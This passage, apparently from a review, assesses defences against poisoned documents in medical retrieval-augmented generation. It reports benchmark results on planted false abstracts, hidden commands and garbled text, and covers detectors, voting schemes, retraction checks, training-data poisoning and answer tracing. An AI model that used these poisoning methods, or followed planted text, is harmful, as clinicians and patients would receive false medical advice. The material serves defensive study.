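It is also unclear whether TrustRAG gives useful answers when nothing is wrong. On 200 ordinary HotpotQA questions, the judge couldn't decide whether TrustRAG's answer was correct in 147 cases, compared with 80 without a defence. Some of its apparent safety may come from long or vague answers that make few definite claims. Dahal and Xiong also adapted the published defences to a common setup, so their results may not match those of the original versions.

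### What a sound report would contain

No single study covered here reports everything a hospital would need. Some items below are recommendations or established practice in the studies, and others are inferences from their results.

- A clean baseline. Dahal and Xiong recommend running the same questions with and without planted material, and with and without any defence. This is especially important for BioASQ's yes/no questions, where every wrong answer matches the planted one, so a misled answer looks the same as an ordinary mistake. *MIRAGE*'s tables don't include a baseline of this kind.
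- Results for both fact-level and document-level targets. This is an inference from the threefold gap between them in *MIRAGE*, since a result for one says little about the other.
- The retrieval success rate, the ASR among retrieved cases, and the end-to-end rate. *MIRAGE* reports all of these except the end-to-end rate. Adding it is an inference from how easily readers can mistake the ASR for a share of all questions.
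- Severity grades. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting serious harm alongside the ASR. Having clinicians grade at least a sample of the answers is an inference from how much their LLM judges disagreed. It would be expensive: *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) puts the number of expert annotations in *First, do NOHARM* at 12,747 and proposes a panel of language models instead. A panel could smooth out one judge's quirks, but researchers would still have to check its grades against clinicians' to find errors that the models share.
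- Refusals, counted separately from right and wrong answers. Dahal and Xiong label them separately, and Lee and colleagues measure mistaken refusals on harmless questions. Counting them both with and without misleading documents is an inference from these two approaches.
- Repeated runs. This too is an inference, supported by Linzmayer and Elhadad's finding that one model changed a fifth of its right answers when asked again with nothing added. The report should also say how it combines the runs, a choice that Chouldechova and colleagues treat as part of the definition of a success rate. If a document misleads the model in 20% of independent attempts, it will succeed at least once in five attempts 67% of the time.
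- Uncertainty intervals that allow for related questions. In Dahal and Xiong's experiment, groups of ten questions shared a pool of planted passages, so the team calculated its intervals for the effects of defences by resampling whole groups. If results within such groups had a correlation of 0.2, 100 questions would carry only about as much information as 36 unrelated ones.

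## Screening documents before the model reads them

A system can screen documents when it adds them to the evidence base, or after retrieving them but before adding them to the prompt. Some checks use facts about a document, such as its publisher or study type, while others use only its wording or embedding. The table lists the checks in the order a system would usually apply them.

| Safeguard | What it examines | What it decides | Evidence from medical material |
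|---|---|---|---|
| Source restriction | Publisher or website | Whether to admit the source | No known test of its effect on answers |
| Provenance record | Origin, version and date of entry | Nothing by itself, but other checks depend on it | No known test |
| Retraction check | The paper's identifier | Whether to remove or label the paper | Tests of finished tools, not of a filter |
| Evidence weighting | Study type, date and methods | How high the paper ranks | Accuracy on exam questions |
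| Text detector | Wording | Whether to remove the document | Planted documents on BioASQ |
| Embedding detector | Position among known documents | Whether to remove the document | Planted documents, mostly off-topic |

### Restricting sources and recording provenance

To restrict sources, developers draw up a list of acceptable journals, publishers or websites, and the system ignores everything else. A list like this would have kept out the bixonimania blog posts, but not false papers in the listed journals.

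Screening documents by source can also exclude sound new findings. In June 2020, a preprint from the British RECOVERY trial reported that dexamethasone, a steroid, reduced deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators. The journal article followed in July and the World Health Organization's guideline in September. A system limited to journal articles would have missed the finding for several weeks, and one limited to WHO guidelines would have missed it for more than two months.

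A narrow collection may also contain fewer sound documents to compete with a false one that gets in. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the reverse by adding correct texts to collections for general-knowledge questions. On Natural Questions, one type of planted document misled the system on 62% of questions. The rate fell to 11% when the team added five correct texts per question, and to 3% when they added 30. For the type that remained most effective, the rate fell from 88% to 50% and then 20%. A language model wrote the added texts to match the questions closely, so adding ordinary papers would probably help less.

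A provenance record lists where a document came from, which version it is, when it entered the collection, and who or what added it. It doesn't show whether the document is true. A hospital that discovers a faulty data feed can use these records to find everything that came through it, and the system can use a paper's PubMed number to check whether the paper was later retracted. Because the software splits documents into chunks, it has to attach the record to each chunk.

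A false paper from a real journal will still have a valid provenance record. Old hospital protocols and scanned guidelines may have none, so requiring complete records would exclude some sound material. Keeping provenance records is sensible, but none of the studies covered here measures whether it reduces wrong answers caused by misleading documents.

### Checking for retractions

A retraction check looks up a paper's identifier in PubMed or a dedicated database such as Retraction Watch's. If the paper has been retracted, the system removes it or attaches a warning. The system has to repeat the check regularly, because a paper may be retracted after it enters the collection.

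Removing retracted papers is safer than labeling them if the model tends to ignore warnings. But a clinician may ask about a retracted paper by name, and a system that has deleted it can't explain what was wrong with it. If a journal retracts a paper and publishes a corrected version, as with the Mediterranean diet trial, a filter that matches titles instead of identifiers might also delete both.

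As described earlier, the check misses papers that have no notice yet, and guidelines that relied on a paper before its retraction.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared the same medical RAG system's answers with and without a retraction filter. The closest evidence comes from tests of finished products, which may or may not use such a filter. Labenbacher and colleagues asked each of their questions twice. A real database lookup should give the same result both times, but the second answer changed the rating in 2 of 75 cases for ChatGPT 4 and in 19 for Consensus. The scoring was strict, and an answer that called a retracted paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong.

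A good result in such a test doesn't prove that a product has a filter either. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, DeepSeek hardly ever relied on retracted papers, but ChatGPT was better at identifying the particular article behind each question. DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers because it didn't find them.

#### Predicting retractions

Some researchers want to flag bad papers before a journal acts. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025) describes a language model that estimates a paper's risk of retraction. The paper also describes a test set of 12,192 biomedical articles, which gives each article's title, abstract, authors, affiliations and journal, and whether PubMed lists it as retracted.

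Predicting retractions could shorten the delay before a notice, but false alarms would be a serious problem because most papers are not retracted. Suppose that journals will eventually retract 1% of new papers, and that a predictor catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 papers, it would flag 80 that will be retracted and 495 that won't. If the system deleted everything flagged, 86% of the deleted papers would never be retracted. A predictor that considers affiliations might also learn to flag papers from everyone at an institution with many past retractions. Using the flags to choose papers for a person to check would be more defensible.

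### Weighting by study type and quality

Doctors already rank evidence. Reviews that combine many studies and randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, usually count for more than studies that only observe patients, and those count for more than reports of single cases. Several recent systems build this ranking into retrieval:

- *Med-R²* (2025) uses the hierarchy to set priorities, especially when retrieved sources conflict. Randomised trials rank second and cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, rank third.
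- *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph* (2026), on sports rehabilitation, gives passages with a higher evidence grade a bonus when their relevance scores are similar. It has five grades.
- *Brain AI Scientist* (2026), a system for psychiatry, puts randomised trials at the top and expert opinion at the bottom. It rates separately how well a study fits the patient, and treats journal metrics only as background.

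*META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate procedure modelled on meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of studies. For each question, the system retrieves 15 articles from a collection of more than four million PubMed articles. It scores each from 1 to 7 for publication type and adds a bonus for recent work. A language model then answers three questions about the study's methods, and the result is a reliability score r. After removing outliers, the system scores how well the study's participants, treatment and outcomes match the patient in the question. It ranks articles by r² multiplied by this match score.

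The outlier step matters most for misleading papers. A language model labels each article as supporting a claim (1), opposing it (0) or irrelevant. The system then calculates τ², a measure of how much the articles disagree beyond what chance would produce, and repeats the calculation without article i:

Δᵢ = (τ² − τ²₋ᵢ) / τ²

Δᵢ is the share of the disagreement that disappears when article i is left out. If Δᵢ exceeds a set limit, the system drops the article unless its reliability score is high enough.

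Suppose four abstracts answer yes to a question and a fifth answers no. Leaving out the fifth removes all disagreement, so its Δ is 1, the highest possible value. Leaving out any one of the other four makes the rest more divided, so that abstract's Δ is negative. The system therefore singles out the fifth abstract, whether it is the only false one or the only correct one.

Weighting documents by a reliability score would probably prevent older observational studies from outweighing the randomised trial of hormone therapy. But a fabricated abstract that claimed to describe a large randomised trial could score well for the same reason, and the bonus for recent work would raise its score further. Weighting would lower the score of Wakefield's paper, which described only 12 children, but not that of the flawed Mediterranean diet trial. It could also give sound early warnings low scores, since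 the first evidence of a rare side effect often comes from case reports.

Sun and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 11.4 percentage points on medical exam questions. The largest gain is the difference between Llama 3 8B's 44.0% and the 32.6% it scored when given articles apparently picked at random from the relevant ones. With no articles, it scored 38.7%. The four small models tested on the MedQA exam set scored 2.4 to 5.3 points higher than they did with no articles, but with 300 questions, differences of that size could be due to chance. The study lists identical random-selection scores for Llama on both question sets, which may be a copying error and would affect the 11.4-point figure.

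Three of the four models did worse with randomly picked articles than with none, so better ranking may mainly undo the harm of poor selection. But these tests measure exam accuracy, and no published test seems to show how often evidence weighting would keep a planted false abstract from reaching the model.

Even judging relevance is hard. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) describes a small Llama model trained on 3,200 expert-labelled question-passage pairs to decide whether a passage contains evidence that helps answer the question. The model reached an F1 of 0.623, compared with 0.442 for GPT-4o without task-specific training. If precision and recall were equal, the filter would discard about 38% of the useful passages, and about 38% of those it kept would be unhelpful. The filter was not built to judge whether the evidence is true, so a false abstract on the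 right subject could pass.

### Why text detectors miss falsehood

Many proposed detectors look for text that seems unnatural. A common measure is perplexity, which captures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

Garbled text scores high because the model can't predict what comes next. In *MIRAGE*'s BioASQ test, genuine documents had a median score of about 1, while documents from one method that produces garbled text had a median close to 5. If these are natural logarithms, the model was about as uncertain as if choosing among three equally likely tokens for the genuine documents and 150 for the garbled ones.

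A false medical claim barely affects this score. If "men" and "women" were swapped in a 300-token abstract that gives the arthritis ratio correctly, the average would rise by less than 0.02, even if the new wording were improbable enough to add 5 to the sum. A true report about a newly named drug, with many unfamiliar terms, could easily score higher than a false report in familiar language. *MIRAGE*'s false documents had a median of about 1, the same as the genuine ones.

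The team also asked GPT-4o mini to classify each document as genuine or planted. The table gives the fact-level results and how often the retriever returned each kind of document.

| Planted documents | Returned in the top five | Share the detector caught |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled text (two methods) | 0% and 0.8% | 100% |
| Visibly unnatural text (CorpusPoisoning) | 66.0% | 86.4% |
| Hidden commands | 59.6% | 27.6% |
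| Fluent false content (three methods) | 38.8% to 75.7% | 0.6% to 2.6% |

The detector caught every document from the two methods that produce garbled text, but those documents rarely reached the model. It caught 2.6% of the documents from *MIRAGE*'s own method, which misled the system most often. The detector clearly helped only against CorpusPoisoning. It would cut that method's end-to-end success rate from 24.8% to about 3% if the documents it missed were as effective as those it caught.

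In the test of *MIRAGE*'s documents, the detector correctly identified 2.6% of the planted ones and 100% of the genuine ones. The published accuracy, 51.3%, is the average of these two rates, which fits a test with equal numbers of planted and genuine documents. A detector that called everything genuine would have scored 50% on such a test.

The detector flagged no genuine documents in the test. If the test included 1,000 of them, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 120 documents in a collection of this size. That many false alarms would be acceptable if the detector worked. It is easy to run and does little harm, but it checks for unusual writing rather than false medical claims.

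Paraphrasing the documents before the model reads them did little for the same reason, since a faithful paraphrase keeps the false claim. The end-to-end rate fell only from 59.3% to 56.3%. *MIRAGE* suggests factual-consistency checks as a future defence but doesn't test them.

### Looking for unusual embeddings

Xian and colleagues designed their detector for an operator who wants to screen new documents before adding them to the collection. The operator starts with documents known to be clean that are linked to the questions the system should protect. The detector finds the average embedding μ of these documents and a matrix Σ that describes how they vary around it. It then scores a new document with embedding x:

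s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Unlike ordinary distance, it accounts for how much the clean documents vary in each direction. Suppose they typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by 1 unit in another. A new document 5 units from the average scores 0.25 if it lies in the first direction and 25 if it lies in the second. Embeddings have so many dimensions that the covariance matrix Σ is hard to estimate reliably, so the team adjusts it slightly towards equal variation in all directions.

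The detector flags any document that scores higher than 95% of clean documents. The team tested it on medical text, using the same collections, retrievers and questions as in their retrieval experiment, including BioASQ. They report near-perfect detection in almost all cases, and a detection rate above 95% for documents made with PoisonedRAG. A simpler check, based only on the length of the embedding, worked with Contriever but not reliably with the other retrievers.

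By design, about 5% of the clean reference documents score above the cut-off. If new clean documents score similarly, an update with 10,000 of them would cause about 500 false alarms. The false-alarm rate could be higher for new subjects. The first papers on a new disease might lie far from everything in the reference set, and the operator would have no clean documents on that disease to add.

The high detection rates also depend on what Xian and colleagues planted. Much of the extra content, such as invented patient details, had nothing to do with the question, and an unusual embedding can reveal that kind of mismatch. An abstract that reverses one finding but otherwise reads like its neighbours should have an embedding close to theirs. The results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary false papers, and an operator would be wrong to expect near-perfect detection of those.

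### Comparing the retrieved documents with each other

A filter can also examine the retrieved documents as a group. TrustRAG does this using similarities among the documents. Zhang and colleagues included it in their benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences. Two of the other defences screen documents using perplexity or the length of the embedding, and the remaining four change the search query or the way the model writes its answer. The benchmark uses five general question sets and expanded versions of them, with 100 questions for each category of attack, but contains no medical text.

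Five of the attacks rely on false content aimed at a particular answer. On Natural Questions, these attacks succeeded on 51% to 89% of all questions without a defence. Neither of the two simple detectors improved on this, with success rates of 50% to 90%. TrustRAG reduced the rates to between 3% and 6%.

That protection had a drawback, which one failed attack shows. The attack's documents almost never reached the top five, so nearly everything TrustRAG examined in those runs was genuine.

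| Question set | Genuine texts TrustRAG removed | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 26% | 99% | 82% |
| HotpotQA | 31% | 97% | 59% |
| MS MARCO | 50% | 97% | 69% |
| BoolQ | 45% | 99% | 90% |
| SQuAD | 29% | 99% | 58% |

The questions in these runs contained an extra trigger phrase, so the figures may differ for ordinary questions. In the same runs, TrustRAG removed nearly all of the genuine texts from the expanded sets. A language model had written most of the correct texts in those sets, and they may have been similar enough to look like a coordinated attack. Real abstracts that report the same finding are less alike, but nobody has measured how TrustRAG would treat them. A system that discards all its evidence has to answer from the model's memory, which may be out of date.

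#### TRIS

*TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, September 2026) combines three checks. The first groups the retrieved documents using a second embedding model and keeps the largest group. The second looks for signs that someone assembled a document to match the question. The third uses a language model to judge whether a document contradicts the model's prior beliefs, and it normally runs only when the first two disagree.

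The team tested TRIS on 100 questions from each of three general question sets, again without medical text. They planted five false passages for each question, retrieved 50 documents, and had GPT-3.5 write the answers. The table gives percentages of all questions. TrustRAG ran with its optional language-model check switched off.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, no defence | 67 | 87 | 64 |
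| ASR, TrustRAG | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| ASR, TRIS | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Accuracy, nothing planted | 76 | 74 | 82 |
| Accuracy under attack, no defence | 33 | 13 | 32 |
| Accuracy under attack, TrustRAG | 74 | 57 | 60 |
| Accuracy under attack, TRIS | 74 | 58 | 76 |

TRIS did about as well as TrustRAG on two sets and much better on the third. The scoring method searched each answer for the planted text. Dahal and Xiong found that this method can also count answers that mention a false claim only to reject it.

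The defence worked less well when the team adapted the planted passages to it. On Natural Questions, the attack success rate was 32% with the first two checks. Adding the third lowered it to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but took an extra 16 to 19 seconds per question.

Munir and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate for the first check, but it can be estimated from their figures. In the adapted test on Natural Questions, the check removed about 17 of the 50 documents per question, and only two or three of those were planted. It therefore discarded about a third of the genuine documents, and about a quarter on HotpotQA. Many of these were probably irrelevant, so losing them may not have mattered.

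TRIS also needs many documents to compare. When the system retrieved only five, as in *MIRAGE*'s main experiment, the ASR was between 85% and 93%. The team attributes this to the unreliability of grouping so few documents. The five planted passages could also have filled all five places, leaving no genuine passages to keep. A hospital would have to retrieve a larger pool, screen it, and then pass a few documents to the model. If most of the retrieved papers are out of date, keeping the largest group has the same weakness as META-RAG's outlier test.

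The third check depends on what the model learned in training, so the team tried it on ten questions about later events. It made no judgement on any of them and wrongly removed none of the 50 genuine documents, while the first two checks removed all 30 planted ones. That is reassuring for subjects on which the model has no prior answer. A harder case arises in medicine when the model confidently gives an answer that a new trial has overturned. TRIS is supposed to keep a contradicting document if there is evidence of a legitimate update, but the ten questions didn't test this. A model trained before 2002 would have learned that hormone therapy protects the heart, and it might have rejected the trial that showed otherwise.

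## Safeguards when answers are written and used in care

A false abstract that gets past every filter reaches the model along with any sound abstracts the system retrieved. Developers can still change the model's instructions, how it combines documents, and when it declines to answer. Software can then check the finished answer before a clinician decides whether to act on it.

### Warnings and paraphrasing

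The easiest safeguard to add is a warning in the prompt. In its fact-level BioASQ test, *MIRAGE* told GPT-4o mini to look for logical inconsistencies in the retrieved documents and to ignore any commands in them. It also tested having a model reword the question before the search or the documents after it. The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

| Safeguard | Retrieval success rate | ASR among retrieved cases | End-to-end success rate |
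|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 78.34% | 59.3% |
| Warning in the prompt | 75.7% | 73.05% | 55.3% |
| Reworded question | 74.3% | 75.10% | 55.8% |
| Reworded documents | 75.7% | 74.37% | 56.3% |

Out of 1,000 users, 593 would have received a misled answer without the warning, which would have spared about 40 of them. A false abstract can be perfectly consistent, so telling the model to look for inconsistencies may not expose it. Rewording the documents raised the attack success rate of CorpusPoisoning, whose documents are visibly unnatural, from 37.58% to 45.61%, possibly because it made the awkward text more convincing.

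A warning can also make a model reject sound information. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave five models simulated tools and 196 false notices, such as fake payment requests, each paired with a genuine counterpart. A warning cut Gemini 3.6 Flash's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but its correct actions on genuine notices also fell, from 89% to 48%. Both drops were smaller for Gemma 2 27B (72% to 52% for harmful actions and 99% to 92% for correct ones), while Qwen3-14B still carried out 97% of the harmful requests. Paying a bill is a different task from summarising a trial, but a warning could similarly make a medical system reject a sound trial with a surprising result.

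A more specific warning might have fewer drawbacks. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) describes a two-step method in which one model checks the question and the evidence for claims that contradict established medical knowledge. The answering model then receives a list of the suspect claims along with the evidence. Because the first model relies on its training, it would have little basis for flagging a false result about a new drug.

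### Answering from each document separately

When retrieved abstracts share a prompt, one false abstract can affect how the model interprets all the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called RobustRAG that prevents this. The model answers the question separately from each passage or small group of passages. In one version, software then extracts keywords from these answers and counts how many answers contain each one. The model writes the final answer from the most frequent keywords, so no prompt contains all the passages.

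Suppose the system retrieves ten abstracts for the arthritis question, eight of which lead to the answer "women", and it keeps any keyword that appears at least three times. One planted abstract can replace one of the eight and add the answer "men". "Women" still appears seven times, while "men" appears only once and is discarded.

In simplified form, let c be the number of separate answers that contain the right keyword before anyone plants anything, k′ the number of planted passages, and μ the minimum count. The right keyword survives, and a false one that no sound passage supports does not, if

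k′ < μ ≤ c − k′

Xiang and colleagues call a question "certified" if they can prove that no planted passages, up to a fixed number, would make the answer wrong. This condition doesn't depend on what the passages say, which is its main advantage over a detector. A detector may fail against a document unlike those in its tests.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when no passages were planted, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. The team could prove that the answer would stay correct under attack for 38% of the questions. For another 33%, the answer was correct without an attack, but the team couldn't prove that it would stay correct under one. In tests with actual attacks, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%. The main tests used ten passages, one of them planted, and models from 2023.

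The proof assumes that sound, useful passages outnumber planted ones. That may not be true for a rare disease with three relevant papers, or for a subject where a paper mill has published several versions of one manuscript. The count also weights every vote equally, so older studies of hormone therapy could outvote the later trial.

Nearly all of Bal and Puhan's medical questions from BioASQ needed several passages, so a model that reads each passage alone may often lack a complete answer to vote for. Reading passages in larger groups helps, but one planted passage can then corrupt the whole group's answer. KeywordAgg, the similar method Dahal and Xiong tested, barely reduced endorsed false answers on HotpotQA, where questions also require facts from several passages.

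Later methods relax the rule that all passages count equally. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses signals such as a document's search rank to choose which documents to trust, and proves limits on what an attacker can achieve. A medical version could use study type instead of rank, though the system would then trust a fabricated trial more because it is labeled a trial. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several sets of three texts from the eight it retrieves and combines the model's internal representations of them. Its test collections cover general knowledge, and none of these methods seems to have a published medical test.

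### Debate and repeated searching

Instead of counting votes, a system can have several instances of a model argue about the documents. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, compared this approach with three others on 921 questions from Natural Questions, with one misleading document planted for each. All four systems used GPT-5-mini:

- The ordinary system read ten passages and answered once.
- The agent could search again, with new wording, until it had enough evidence.
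- In the debate system, ten instances each answered from one passage, read one another's answers and revised their own. Another instance then wrote the final answer.
- The recursive system wrote code to sort through all passages on the topic, typically about 2,600, and called itself to examine parts of them.

The table shows the results for a misleading document designed to be persuasive. The ASR is calculated only from the questions that each system answered correctly when no misleading document was planted. The last four columns are shares of all 921 questions, calculated from Korn's published counts and rates.

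| System | Right, nothing planted | ASR | Right | Wrong | Several answers, no choice | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0% | 81.9% | 16.5% | 72.5% | 10.9% | 0.1% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 43.8% | 51.5% | 29.3% | 18.2% | 1.0% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 45.5% | 26.9% | 1.5% | 52.2% | 19.4% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 24.4% | 69.1% | 29.2% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

The debate system and the agent look about equally vulnerable by ASR, but they failed in very different ways. Korn counts an answer as misled if it contains the false answer and doesn't settle on the right one, so an answer that lists both counts as misled. Only 14 of the debate system's 921 answers were plainly wrong, compared with 270 of the agent's. The debate system mostly failed to decide, and even with nothing planted it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions. Korn's version differs from the original debate design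 and, with nothing planted, performed much worse than the original's inventors had reported, so a better version might keep the low error rate and answer more often.

The recursive system answered the most questions correctly under attack. But it also read about 260 times as many passages as the ordinary system, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its method from that of the extra sound evidence. It took a median of 79.5 seconds per question, compared with 6.4 for the ordinary system and 11.0 for the agent.

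The agent may be the most practical of the four. Korn also planted plainly written false passages, which are closer to an honest error or an outdated paper. When the retriever returned one for a question the system could otherwise answer, the ASR was 49.3% for the ordinary system and 14.9% for the agent. This fits the MedMisBench result that web search helped Gemini 3.1 Pro much more than a warning did. However, Korn's questions are trivia with plenty of sound evidence on Wikipedia. A second search on a new drug may only return the same two papers.

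### Disclosing a conflict or declining to answer

If the retrieved documents disagree, the system can show the clinician the disagreement instead of choosing one answer. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) gives the example of two documents with different doses for the same drug. The difference may come from a real guideline revision or a fabricated update. When the evidence doesn't favour either explanation, its system leaves the conflict visible to the model that writes the answer.

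A model can mention a conflict between sources and still give bad advice. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, tested small open models in conversations about health, finance and other subjects, with some misleading documents among those retrieved. Of the four main models, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned contradictions most often (51% of the time) but also gave dangerous final advice most often (67%). Mistral 7B mentioned them least (12%) and was the safest (18%). Explicit permission to be uncertain cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate of dangerous advice by about half but raised Llama 3 8B's by a fifth. The automated judge that rated the advice agreed poorly with human reviewers and greatly overestimated the danger, so the rates themselves mean little. The human reviewers confirmed that mentioning a contradiction did not indicate safer advice, and that the prompt helped Qwen2.5-7B, but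 they found a reduction of a third instead of a half.

Systems rarely disclose problems with the evidence in a useful way unless developers design them to. In Korn's experiment, the ordinary system answered correctly and pointed out a problem with the evidence in only about 3% to 4% of cases, after a correction for the judge's errors. The debate system did both in about 10% to 11%.

Declining to answer is the most cautious choice, but the system has to know when to do it. In their tests with correct and incorrect web pages, Han and colleagues found the model's confidence a poor guide. They therefore trained a detector to estimate r, the probability that an answer is both confident and wrong, and combined it with the model's confidence c:

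score = (1 − α) × c − α × r

With α at 0.5, both parts of the score have equal weight. The system answers the questions with the highest scores and declines the rest. When it aimed to answer half of the questions, it was more accurate than with confidence alone, by 20.4 percentage points when the model had only the incorrect page and by 10.4 points when it had both pages with the incorrect one first.

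Those gains would be hard to reproduce in a hospital. Han and colleagues trained a separate detector for each arrangement of pages, but hospital staff wouldn't know whether their system had retrieved a false document. A detector trained on other arrangements was no better than chance with only the incorrect page (AUROC 0.460) and worse than plain confidence with both pages. The 920 test items also come from only 81 questions, so the detector may partly have learned which questions are difficult.

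A system that declines to answer can still be useful if it shows the conflicting papers. A refusal without them gives the clinician no information, and *First, do NOHARM* showed that omitted advice can also harm patients.

### Checking the finished answer

Some systems check each statement after the model has written it. *VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source example that searches about 25.5 million PubMed abstracts. A small language model reads the ten top-ranked abstracts and writes an answer with a PubMed number after each claim. The system then splits the answer into single claims, and another model decides whether the cited abstract supports each claim, contradicts it or does neither. This second model outperformed GPT-4 on HealthVer, a benchmark of health claims paired with scientific evidence.

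Košprdić and colleagues cite earlier work in which only about half of generated sentences had proper citations, and about a quarter of the citations didn't support the claim. If a model writes "men" in answer to the arthritis question but cites an abstract that says "women", VerifAI's check should catch the mismatch.

The check can't catch errors in the abstract itself. If an abstract wrongly reports three men with the disease for every woman, an answer that repeats this ratio will pass. Košprdić and colleagues state that they test whether the retrieved evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. The check could even penalise a correct answer. If a model ignored the false ratio and wrote that the disease is more common in women, but cited the same abstract, the check would warn that the source contradicts the claim. Comparing each claim with all ten abstracts, not just the cited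 one, would at least reveal that the abstracts disagree.

When a source supports a false claim, the checker needs another reference to detect the error. Alber and colleagues built one to address poisoned training data in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training data. According to the summary in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful responses rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests stayed the same.

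One safeguard extracts the medical relations in an answer, such as "drug A treats disease B", and flags any that have no match in a biomedical knowledge graph. It caught 91.9% of harmful responses, with an F1 of 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. False alarms would make up a larger share of flags in ordinary use if harmful answers were rarer than in the test.

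Because the method examines only the answer, it could also work when the falsehood comes from a retrieved paper. But Alber and colleagues designed it for poisoned training data, and their results don't show how well it would work with retrieval. A true finding from last month might not be in the graph yet. A simple link, such as one between arthritis and women, also wouldn't reveal a wrong ratio or dose. Yang, Xu and colleagues showed that one fabricated abstract can sometimes add a false link to a graph that software builds from the literature.

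### What a clinician can check

Clinicians have little time to check answers. In a 1999 *BMJ* study by Ely, Osheroff and colleagues, family doctors in Iowa spent less than two minutes on average looking for an answer to a question about a patient's care. Search tools have improved since then, but consultations are still short.

A clinician can confirm in a couple of minutes that one cited paper exists and read the sentence that supports the answer. The PubMed record also shows the date, the type of study and any retraction notice, and the abstract usually describes the patients. These checks catch invented citations, misread results and some outdated evidence, but not fabricated data in an unretracted paper. If a current guideline covers the question, comparing the answer with it is a better test of the claim itself.

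Experiments suggest that clinicians often miss wrong advice from AI. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had received training in AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors' diagnostic accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations contained no deliberate errors.

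Explanations may not prevent clinicians from being misled by incorrect AI predictions. In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI and 11.3 percentage points lower with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Adding images that showed which parts of an X-ray the model had relied on didn't significantly reduce this drop.

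Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, the most experienced group rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and about 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

None of these experiments gave clinicians an answer that cited a false paper. A citation might prompt some of them to check the answer, or it might make the answer more convincing. Researchers could test this by giving clinicians the same wrong answer with and without a false abstract that supports it.

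Automated monitoring can't catch everything clinicians miss. The monitor that Linzmayer and Elhadad tested worked best when it had access to a model's full reasoning. The companies behind the leading commercial models withhold that text, so a hospital using one of those models could monitor only the final answers.

### Tracing and withdrawing a bad document

When someone reports a wrong answer, the hospital needs to know what text the model was given. A link to the current index isn't enough, because the document may have changed since the answer was written. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) recommends keeping the question, the answer, the document identifiers, the boundaries of each chunk and the exact text that went into the prompt. A hospital would also have to protect these logs, since the questions may contain details about patients.

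One tracing method starts from an answer that a person or a monitoring system has flagged. It hides parts of the logged text, runs the same prompt again, and checks whether the wrong answer disappears. If the answer changes from "men" to "women" when one sentence is missing, that sentence is the likely cause. The test can mislead if several documents support the same false claim, because hiding one leaves the others in place. Answers also vary between runs, so a single changed answer is weak evidence.

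Tracing an answer to a single sentence is useful when a long document is mostly sound but contains one bad passage. If a study is fabricated, the hospital should withdraw the whole paper, including every chunk, any copies in other collections, and any stored answers based on it. Staff can then search the logs for other answers that used the paper and tell the clinicians who received them. Without logs, deleting the paper protects future users but doesn't help patients whose doctors have already read an answer based on it.

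The hospital should also test the system again after each update to the index, because new documents can change an answer even if the model stays the same. A fixed set of questions with known answers is good for finding general faults, such as a broken retriever, but it will often miss a single bad paper. If a false paper affects one question in 1,000, a random set of 300 questions has only about a 26% chance of including an affected one. A more direct test would be to write a few questions about each important new document and compare the answers before and after the update.

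### What regulators require

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or similar signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records, published studies or guidelines. It must support recommendations to health professionals, so a tool for patients doesn't qualify. Finally, professionals must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

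The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in nonbinding guidance that it reissued in January 2026. The guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on, how they validated the software, and its known limits. The FDA doesn't expect clinicians to be able to review recommendations meaningfully in time-critical situations, so software for emergencies generally doesn't qualify for the exemption. The 2026 version is more lenient than the 2022 one in some respects. For example, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

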